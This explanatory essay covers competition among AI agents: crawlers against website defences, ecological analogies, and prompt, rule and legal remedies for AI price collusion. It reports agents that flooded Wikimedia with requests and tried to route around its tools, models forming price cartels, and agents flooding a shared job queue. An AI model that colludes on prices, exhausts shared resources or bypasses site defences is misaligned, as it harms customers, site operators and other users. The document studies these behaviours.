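Some sites responded with computational gates, which make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads. Open-source projects especially use them, since many can't afford to sue. If the puzzle takes one second, a reader will barely notice it, but a crawler that wants a million pages needs about 278 hours of processor time. At 5 cents an hour, though, that costs only about $14. The gate can discourage careless crawling, but it won't stop a company determined to get the pages, and it slows down readers with old phones.

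A charge per visit deals with the incentive more directly. In the earlier example, the company would stop making the extra visit if it had to pay the website's cost of 0.3 cents. In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of such charges, called Pay Per Crawl (Computer Weekly, *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*). A year later, it opened a waiting list for a service that would let sites charge for any page, dataset or software tool (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Charging was still at an early stage by then, although blocking was already widespread.

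#### The dispute over mixed crawlers

Some crawlers collect pages for both search and AI training. A site that blocks such a crawler to keep its content out of training may also disappear from search results. A search company can therefore use sites' dependence on it for readers to obtain training data.

Cloudflare challenged this arrangement in July 2026 by dividing AI traffic into search, training and agents acting for users (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). From 15 September, new sites would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, but still allow search. According to Search Engine Journal, the new defaults would also cover existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings, and a crawler with several purposes would have to follow the strictest rule for any of them. A site that refused training would block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers,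 among others, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

By August, the threat had narrowed. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system that would let transparent crawlers through and block opaque ones. On the day of the deadline, Cloudflare announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and still appear in search (*Have it both ways*, 2026).

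Cloudflare had more bargaining power than any single website. A site that refuses to let AI companies train on its content withholds little of the world's text, and the companies can usually find something similar elsewhere. But Cloudflare handles traffic for nearly 20% of the internet, so its default settings can make many sites refuse at once, without the sites having to agree on anything. Cloudflare also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells protection against crawlers and plans to handle the payments.

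### Are the crawlers themselves adapting?

In the race over data, engineers and managers at firms make most of the strategic decisions, such as what a crawler collects, how often it returns, whether it identifies itself and whether to pay. The race therefore provides little evidence of how AI agents behave when they make their own choices.

Agents with more freedom have begun to cause similar problems. In October 2026, Wikimedia reported activity by agents that it linked to OpenAI. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the statement, the agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of facts.

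That traffic may have contributed to an outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries to the service timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia describes the agents as only a possible cause.

Some agents also tried, without success, to use Wikimedia's public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. If nobody told the agents to do this, it is closer to a crawler finding its own way around an obstacle. Other agents left notes about their tasks in the tool, but Wikimedia found no evidence that agents used the notes to coordinate. The account also doesn't describe the agents competing with other companies' crawlers or changing their behavior in response to them.

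## How far do the ecological comparisons hold?

Several ideas used to explain competing AI agents, such as niches, competitive exclusion and the Red Queen, come from the study of organisms that breed, inherit their traits and change slowly. AI agents don't do these things in the usual sense, so predictions that work for species may fail for agents.

### Test tubes and a savings bank

In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause describes growing two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria, in the same test tubes. Gause replaced their food every day to keep the supply constant, and removed a tenth of the animals to count them. When grown alone, *P. aurelia* reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. When grown together, they were using all the food by the fifth day, with *P. aurelia* at about 65 units and *P. caudatum* at about 25. *P. aurelia* then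 gradually displaced *P. caudatum*.

This result depended on Gause's daily removals as well as on overlap. One unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, which equals the ratio of their capacities, 105/64. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this is the boundary case, in which any mixture of the two species that uses all the food would persist. The removals favored *P. aurelia* because it grew faster and refilled more of the gap each time.

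The conditions also mattered. Waste from the bacteria that Gause used as food slowed *P. caudatum*, which otherwise grew faster than its rival. And when Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species that ate mainly yeast, both survived, according to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarizes the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." To explain it, Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half from each. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually owns everything. If they start with equal savings, that depositor has 99% of the money after about 47,000 years.

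Hardin admits that experiments can't refute the principle on its own. If two similar species coexist, a believer can always conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin defends the principle by arguing that scientists test whole theories, not single laws, and that scientists who accept it have to explain every case of coexistence. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in the same journal, called the principle a "trite maxim" that could lead researchers to neglect important evidence.

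Competitive exclusion has mathematical exceptions too. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can live on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs of exclusion had all assumed a linear formula for growth rates.

Hardin also applied the principle to business. A firm that doubts it can win in unrestrained competition can form a cartel with its rivals or sell a slightly different product. These options correspond to restraint and division into niches among AI agents.

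### The Red Queen and the fossils

Van Valen proposed the Red Queen to explain a pattern in fossils. From the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, Van Valen argued that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. If a group's risk of extinction is δ per million years, the number of groups left after t million years is

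N(t) = N₀e^(−δt),

where N₀ is the number at the start. With δ = 0.1, half the groups disappear in about 7 million years, and half of the rest in the next 7 million.

This is surprising because one might expect adaptation to make old groups safer than new ones. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains Van Valen's answer that each species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting.

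Biologists soon questioned whether extinction rates are constant. Solé describes a rival account, the *Court Jester*, in which competition between species matters most over short periods, while changes in climate and geology matter more over long ones. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) found that, in a simple three-species game, every species adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes.

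### Programs that compete for processor time

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. The first program had 80 instructions, and random copying errors produced new programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that one descendant needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster.

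Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the arms race that followed. Parasites evolved that copied themselves using other programs' code. Hosts then evolved immunity, and new parasites evolved that got around it. Other programs hijacked the parasites to reproduce themselves and drove the parasites extinct. The hijackers' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded those groups.

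In most simulated evolution, the software scores each candidate and copies the winners. Ray wanted the programs' own interactions to decide which survived. But he still designed the operating system, which determined whether one program could become another's parasite.

### Trading strategies as species

In financial markets, the "population" of a strategy is the money invested in it. Farmer showed in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* that if traders reinvest their profits and buying raises the price according to a simple rule, these populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations.

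*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) later simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors buy shares that look cheap compared with expected dividends, trend followers buy when the price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell mostly at random.

Each strategy's return depends on how much money the others have. Value investors profit from the noise traders' mistakes, so they earn more when noise traders are richer. As more money is invested in the value strategy, each value investor earns less. Similarly, trend followers profit from price movements that tend to continue, but they eliminate this pattern once they hold about 40% of the money.

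The model has a balance point where all three strategies earn 2.05% a year, about the same as simply holding the shares. The table shows how each strategy's annual return would change, in percentage points, if a strategy gained another 1% of the market's total wealth:

| Return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
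| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Ecologists call this a *community matrix*. When a strategy grows, its own return falls and the returns of the other two rise, because a departure from the balance point creates mistakes for them to exploit. But these effects change with the distribution of wealth. When value investors hold 55% of the money, growth in trend following lowers value investors' return, while growth in value investing still raises trend followers' return, which makes the trend followers predators. Scholl and colleagues conclude that simple Lotka–Volterra equations, which treat such effects as constant, describe this market poorly.

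In the model, wealth drifts toward the balance point very slowly, because luck makes small differences in skill hard to detect. Suppose one strategy's *Sharpe ratio*, its average annual return divided by the variability of that return, is 0.1 higher than another's. Confirming that difference at two standard deviations takes about (2/0.1)² = 400 years of data. Even after 200 simulated years, the strategies' wealth was often more than 20% away from the balance point.

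These fluctuations made prices unstable, especially when value investors had suddenly lost money and trend followers were rich. In one simulated run, a formula based on the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in how far prices strayed from true values. The researchers fitted and checked the formula on the same run, so these figures measure how well it explains past data, not how well it forecasts.

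#### Trading too fast for people

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) applied the comparison to real markets. It found 18,520 sudden jumps and crashes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and the jumps less than 950, too short for a person to step in. The paper presents them as a sign that markets had switched abruptly from trading by a mixture of people and machines to trading by machines alone.

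The speed of these events doesn't prove that machines caused them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007 and 2008 with 2014 and 2021, names the behavior of human traders as another possible cause. A person who can't react within 650 milliseconds can still start the fall by placing a large order.

### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

The population equations assume that successful types multiply, that offspring inherit their parents' traits, that traits change slowly, and that the resources stay the same.

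#### Success and copying

Trading fits the first assumption well, because the money invested in a strategy grows with its profits almost by definition. For most AI agents, people decide how many copies to run, and a company can launch a million copies of an agent that has no record of success. In the selection experiments by Willis and colleagues, the researchers wrote the rule that copied successful agents more often.

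This matters most when the starting numbers decide the winner. In the earlier example with an overlap of 1.2, an agent with 50 customers drove out one with 40. If the second agent's maker had given 20 more people a free trial, it would have won.

#### Inheritance

An AI agent can pass on an exact copy of its prompt and model, while no animal can copy itself exactly. But an agent's maker can rewrite any part of it on purpose, and a rival can copy its best ideas, as the restaurant managers copied each other's menus. A new version of a model may also behave differently from the last, as when cooperation jumped between two versions of Gemini Flash.

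Deliberate changes can also speed up evolution. Random changes to ordinary computer code almost always break it, so Ray invented a language of 32 instructions whose programs could survive mutation. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model evolved Core War programs by writing changes that worked, although Ray had thought such programs were unlikely to evolve.

More fundamentally, the equations treat the harm one type does to another as a fixed trait, but that harm can change when agents reason about their rivals. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut in full when future profit counted and only partly when it didn't, so the same agent would need different coefficients depending on its prompt.

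#### Speed

Exclusion takes time. An agent whose customer base grows 10% faster than a rival's each month, from an equal start, needs about 48 months to reach 99% of the market. Few models stay on the market unchanged for that long. Claude Opus 5 was joining cartels, but its successor was rejecting them only two months later. The equations can show which way a market is heading at a given moment, but the agents may change before the market gets there.

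#### Resources

Many of the things AI agents compete for can respond to the agents, unlike the bacteria used as food in Gause's experiments. Buyers in the simulated metal auction turned down high prices, and websites began to block crawlers or charge them. Models of predators and prey that both adapt would fit these cases better than models of two species sharing a fixed supply of food.

### Do similar competitors separate?

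Whether AI agents divide into niches depends on whether they differ to begin with and whether failure changes them. The learners in NichePopulation specialised, but only winners learned, and most of the specialisation came from a bonus for having a niche. Copies of the same language model gave matching answers far more often than people did, even when researchers rewarded the copies for differing.

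Biology may explain why copies of an agent struggle to divide into niches. Species separate when individuals that eat something slightly different leave more offspring. Identical agents don't start with such differences, and in most crowding experiments nobody replaced the agents that did badly.

Under competitive exclusion, one competitor may also eliminate the other, as Lin and colleagues saw in most runs of their investment game. Anyone who counts both separation and takeover as support for the theory should say in advance which one it predicts.

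### Do arms races persist?

Most of the experiments contradict this prediction. The hide-and-seek agents seem to have run out of new strategies, and change slowed in *Digital Red Queen* as the list of past opponents grew. In the public-goods game, both sides ended up cooperating. Most of the Mythos 5 agents that fought over a codebase made peace within hours. Even Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new.

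These were small, closed worlds with a limited number of moves. The contest between websites and AI crawlers has lasted longer, partly because people on both sides keep inventing new tools and rules. An arms race may need such additions from outside to continue, which fits the Court Jester account at least as well as the Red Queen.

### Does diversity make the whole more stable?

Adding another type of trader can make a market more or less stable, depending on the kind of diversity it adds and on what should be stable. In Scholl and colleagues' market, trend followers made prices more volatile and value investors made them less so. *From Minority Games to real markets* reports a similar split in the minority game, where volatility rises with the number of speculators and falls with the number of producers, who trade in a fixed way.

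Differences between AI traders help when they stop all the traders from making the same mistake at once. In Ross and colleagues' market, every language model received the same bad advice, so a mixture of models would have helped only if some had rejected the advice.

In Lee's pricing experiment, diversity made the market less stable. When there was one seller of each kind, prices seldom settled, but customers paid less than in the steadier all-Claude market. Stability is not always desirable, since a successful cartel is also stable.

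### Measuring how agents affect each other

The best argument for the comparison is that it suggests things to measure. Researchers could build a community matrix for AI agents by adding one agent of each type to a group and recording how everyone's payoff changes. Chong and colleagues' minority-game pilot came close to this. The stronger model lost its advantage as its numbers rose, which ecologists would call crowding.

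Van Valen's law suggests also testing whether an agent that has led for a long time is any safer than a new leader. In *CodeClash* with six players, the winner changed from one round to the next 48% of the time. If every leader faced that risk, 14% would keep the lead through the next three rounds, however long they had already led. Long-time leaders that did better than this would have an advantage that rivals weren't eroding.

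Such measurements are easier with AI agents than with animals or investors. Scholl and colleagues point out that few people have studied real markets this way because doing so requires records of who traded with whom. With AI agents, researchers can keep complete records, copy the whole group and rerun it with one agent removed.

### Who chose the rewards?

The main objection is that words like "evolution" and "survival" can make a designer's choice look like a law of nature. In one market, Pilgrim and colleagues set the same price for right and wrong answers, which made carelessness profitable. Someone who saw only that market might conclude that competition itself favors careless agents.

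The same applies to the grid game, where Red's choice between attacking and building depended on how the researchers rewarded it. Ecologists don't need to ask who set the rules, because nobody did. For AI agents, that is often the most useful question, since the rules are usually easier to change than the agents.

Researchers can combine measuring interactions with asking who set the rewards. A community matrix describes how agents affect one another under one set of rewards. If researchers measured it again after changing the rewards, they could estimate how much of the rivalry came from the agents and how much from the market their designers had put them in.

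## What moves agents from one pattern to another?

Rewards shape much of what competing agents do, so changing the rewards should change the pattern. People can change them by modifying the agents, the rules of the environment, or the law that binds the agents' owners. Competition often continues in a different form after such a change.

### Changing the agents

The cheapest change is a few words in a prompt. In September 2026, Garra compared this with two stronger measures, using the DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that had charged more with the first pricing prompt than with the second. Garra ran each measure seven times with each prompt:

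- *A warning.* The prompt told sellers that someone was monitoring the market. Nothing else changed.
- *Expected damages.* The simulation deducted a penalty from each seller's profit, equal to its accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection that rose with the average price. Sellers saw the reduced profit but not the formula.
- *A third seller.* In every round, a newcomer charged a random price around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

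| Measure | Average price, first prompt | Price index, first prompt | Runs above the competitive price, of 7 | Average price, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 | 1.29 |

The last row overstates how far prices fell below the competitive level. Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and the reported figures imply a monopoly price only about 0.15 higher. An index of −0.37 therefore means that prices were about five cents below the competitive level.

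The penalty worked even though it took less than 5% of the sellers' profit on average, and Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' notes that they had noticed a regulator. Its design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't, because it is the same however high the price. But Garra's penalty is calculated from the competitive and monopoly prices, which are known in a simulation and which a real regulator would have to estimate.

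The sizes of these effects are uncertain because they come from seven runs of one model. Garra tested whether the gap between the two prompts persisted under each measure, but not whether each measure lowered prices by more than chance would. The ranking is still plausible because a warning doesn't change the profit from high prices. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sellers also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But a firm could omit this instruction, and a program like Tian's, which rewrites prompts to raise profits, might remove it without anyone asking it to.

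Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also compared a prompt telling firms not to collude with a system that kept a permanent log and enforced published rules while the firms traded. In their market with two firms and two goods, the system reduced market division more than the prompt did. However, their measure of collusion doesn't include prices, so the result doesn't establish that customers paid less.

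### Putting people among the agents

Some firms will go on setting prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) is a theoretical study of how one such seller affects a group of colluding AI agents. In its model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each sets a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest gets every customer. The AI sellers' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The human seller follows a no-regret strategy, which does about as well in the long run as the best single price would have done.

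Suppose the agents all charge 1 and share the customers equally, so each earns 1/N per round. Then a human replaces one of them.

1. In equilibrium, no seller gains by changing its strategy, so the human earns at most 1/N.
2. If the cheapest rival charged more than p in a share q of the rounds, the human could have earned p × q by always charging p. A no-regret seller doesn't miss such a chance, so p × q can be at most 1/N. The cheapest rival therefore charges more than p in at most 1/(Np) of the rounds.
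3. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 gives an average market price of at most

(ln N + 1)/N.

The formula gives a price of 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues also constructed an equilibrium in which the price stays at this level, so no better guarantee is possible. When profits are unequal, the same formula holds up to a constant factor, provided the human replaces a seller whose profit is at or below the median.

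The price falls because the agents carry out their threats. For example, they might all charge 1 until somebody undercuts them, then charge 1/N forever. This threat deters a seller that thinks ahead, but the human undercuts anyway, and from then on everyone sells at about 1/N.

This result wouldn't cover agents that never retaliate, because their high prices aren't an equilibrium. A human could undercut them slightly and take every customer at a price still close to 1. This exception matters because most of the prompted models in Tran and Yu's enforcement audit didn't punish a price cut.

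There are two other exceptions. The price can stay near 1 if the human replaces the seller with the highest profit, because the agents may direct their threats mainly at each other. It can also stay near 1 if the agents know that a human has joined, which more capable agents might well notice, and settle on new strategies in response.

With several human sellers, the guarantee no longer depends on what the agents do. If M of them use no-regret strategies, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two and 0.09 for five. This assumes that people price this way, but Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents. In a third study, markets that mixed people and agents sometimes had lower prices than markets of people alone.

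### Taking the prize out of a speed race

Changing a rule can move agents to a different pattern even when changing one competitor can't. High-speed trading is the best-studied case. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at 100.00, and news from another exchange raises the share's value to 100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to buy. Whoever's message arrives first gains five cents a share, and a rival whose message arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing. Firms therefore pay for microwave links, faster hardware and space next to the exchange. The prize remains even when all the firms are equally fast, because the exchange still has to process someone's message first.

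Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out failed orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they could see who lost as well as who won.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

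Investors pay for these races indirectly, because a firm that expects to lose some of them widens the gap between its buying and selling prices to cover the loss. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other trades about 0.53 hundredths of a percent of their value, out of a total trading cost of just over 3 hundredths. Ending the races would therefore cut that cost by about 17%. They put the sums at stake in share trading worldwide at around $5 billion a year. These figures are calculated from one exchange's data rather than measured in a market that changed its rules.

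Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at a single price. In the example, every firm that had seen the news would bid in the same auction. A bid of 100.01 would lose to one of 100.02, and so on until the price was close to 100.05. Being ten millionths of a second faster would help only if the news arrived in the last ten millionths of a second before the auction, which would happen one time in 10,000. Firms would still compete, but on price, which would benefit whoever posted the original offer.

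### Sharing computing capacity

A job queue can reward speed in the same way. Suppose ten agents want one place, and the system picks at random among the requests it receives. If nine agents send one request a second and the tenth sends 30, the tenth gets the place 77% of the time. If they all send 30, each has a 10% chance again, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second. Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue in a similar way.

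A *scheduler* ends this race if extra or earlier requests don't improve an agent's chances. It could keep one entry per agent and draw among the entries at regular intervals, much as a batch auction handles orders. It also prevents overloads by admitting only as many agents as there is room for, even when their requests are alike. But the scheduler has to identify which accounts belong to the same agent. An agent with 20 accounts, competing against nine honest rivals with one account each, would win 69% of the draws. And if the scheduler favors urgent jobs, agents gain by calling every job urgent.

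A *quota* gives each agent a fixed share, in effect an imposed niche. It suits agents whose needs are similar and steady. If ten agents each get 10 hours on a shared machine, but one needs 2 hours and another needs 30, the first may leave 8 hours unused while the second is 20 hours short.

A *price* adjusts to such differences. It works when agents pay with money that their owners would miss, and when the amount they will pay reflects what the work is worth. Money that rivals would have wasted in a contest goes to the machine's owner, who can use it to buy more capacity. But bidding also gives agents a reason to hold their bids down together, as they did in Yao and colleagues' network game, so a price that stops an arms race can allow tacit collusion.

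Charging also deters agents from claiming capacity they don't intend to use. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine rival booking agents that reserve tables they may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. A deposit on each booking would make it expensive to reserve tables that go unused.

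All these rules work only when someone controls the resource and the agents can share it. No scheduler could have settled the fight over the codebase, because the agents' orders were incompatible.

### Changing the law

Competition law is meant to stop sellers from holding back from competing with each other, but it mostly targets agreements to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. American courts don't treat matching prices as proof of an agreement, since rivals often respond independently to the same conditions. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement must also show *plus factors* beyond the matching prices, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

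That test suits people who meet and make promises, but agents that learn to match each other's prices may leave no evidence of either. The first two plus factors add little in a market with few sellers, because each seller can see that a price cut would provoke another and may hold back for that reason alone. This is lawful, though economists call it tacit collusion. Banning it outright would also be difficult, because a court can order firms to stop exchanging data but can hardly order a shop to ignore the prices on its rival's website.

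#### The casino-hotel case

It is easier to apply the law to shared pricing software. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests allege that the hotels fixed room rates through Rainmaker, a pricing program owned by Cendyn.

According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private data on prices and occupancy. The program combined the hotels' data and recommended a rate to each, which the hotels accepted 90% of the time. Only certain staff at each hotel could override the rate, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode it. In 2022 the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

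Lawyers call this alleged arrangement a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. Cendyn is the hub and the hotels are the spokes, but the guests also have to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels. The lower court found no rim and dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that casino-hotels have an unusually strong motive to fill rooms because guests also gamble, so a hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates. Keeping them high made sense only if the hotel expected its rivals to do the same, and the judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

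Pricing experiments suggest a few explanations other than conspiracy, including fixed habits and mistakes about demand. Prices also rose across the US economy between 2019 and 2022. But at this stage the court had to take the guests' allegations as true and ask only whether they made a conspiracy plausible. It said that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works, and that the guests will face a higher burden later. The decision lets the case proceed without finding that anyone fixed prices.

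The Ninth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have considered such software, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case, also against Cendyn, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees a pattern emerging in which claims of an agreement tend to survive if competitors allegedly gave the software company private data that it pooled to recommend prices, and tend to fail otherwise.

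The Third Circuit drew on a question from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, about a man who collects every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tells all the firms what to charge. She argued that "if it isn't ok for a guy named Bob to do it", an algorithm probably shouldn't do it either.

Most of the language-model sellers in experiments have no shared adviser like Bob. Each sees only public prices and its own sales, and using the same model doesn't give two sellers access to each other's data. The closest match is Tian's set-up, in which one adviser read both sellers' records and wrote instructions for both. A rule against pooling private data would apply to that adviser but not to two agents that match each other's prices on a public board.

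Keppo and colleagues suggest ways for the law to act earlier. In their experiment, hiding one seller's price history from its rival lowered prices, and they read this as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software. They also propose that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give rival sellers the same pricing goals, such as equal patience about future profit.

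### What else would these changes break?

Restraint among sellers hurts customers, but the same mechanism protects shared resources and keeps agents from sabotaging each other. Keppo and colleagues' formula implies that agents need more patience to maintain restraint when rivals are less likely to notice a breach, whether restraint means keeping a price high or leaving enough fish in a lake. A rule that hides agents' actions from each other would therefore weaken both kinds of restraint. Rules aimed at one use of information, such as a ban on pooling private sales data, carry less of this risk.

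Forming a cartel and making a truce also take overlapping skills, since both involve proposing terms that rivals will accept. An early version of Claude Mythos formed cartels in Andon Labs' tests, and Mythos 5 nearly always made a truce in the codebase fight. Training a model to turn down every deal with a competitor might prevent truces as well as cartels. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected cartels every time it considered one, but nobody has reported whether it became worse at settling conflicts.

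Mixing model families involves a similar trade-off. It can keep agents from crowding onto the same choice, and in Lee's market with one seller of each kind, it also kept prices from settling, which benefited customers. But agents that share a machine need to settle into a stable pattern, and mixing families could make that harder. Private random numbers create a related problem, because an agent that deliberately acts at random is harder to predict and its breaches are harder to tell from chance.

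#### Building agents to cooperate

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers should design agents for cooperation from the start. They write that today's methods train an agent as if the world were fixed. Once people deploy the agent, other agents, firms and governments respond, and the patterns it learned stop holding. Others adapt sooner when the agent exploits a pattern more heavily.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent couldn't simply predict those responses, because a new agent creates situations with no precedent in its data, others react to being predicted, and the combinations quickly become too many to model. They add that even a correct prediction wouldn't entitle one system to decide for everyone affected.

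Another objection is that competition will produce cooperation without any special design, because users will abandon agents that cause trouble. They reply that this happens only when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating, and when selection works before the damage builds up. But AI agents are often anonymous, and their makers can retrain them at any time. If this reply is right, cartels should be fragile for the same reasons, but the pricing experiments wouldn't show it because they keep the same sellers together for hundreds of rounds.

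Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents against others that adapt, to treat rules and institutions as part of the design, and to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions. They argue for this without testing it experimentally, and their argument depends on defining cooperation as the process by which a society selects good outcomes over bad ones. A cartel doesn't count as cooperation under that definition, and they list the language-model price experiments among the bad outcomes. But an agent in a market has no such label to go by when a rival makes an offer that would leave both of them better off.

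Their point about legitimacy suggests that we can tell the difference by asking whether the people harmed had a say. Customers have no say in a cartel, and the users whose agents lost the codebase tournament had none either.
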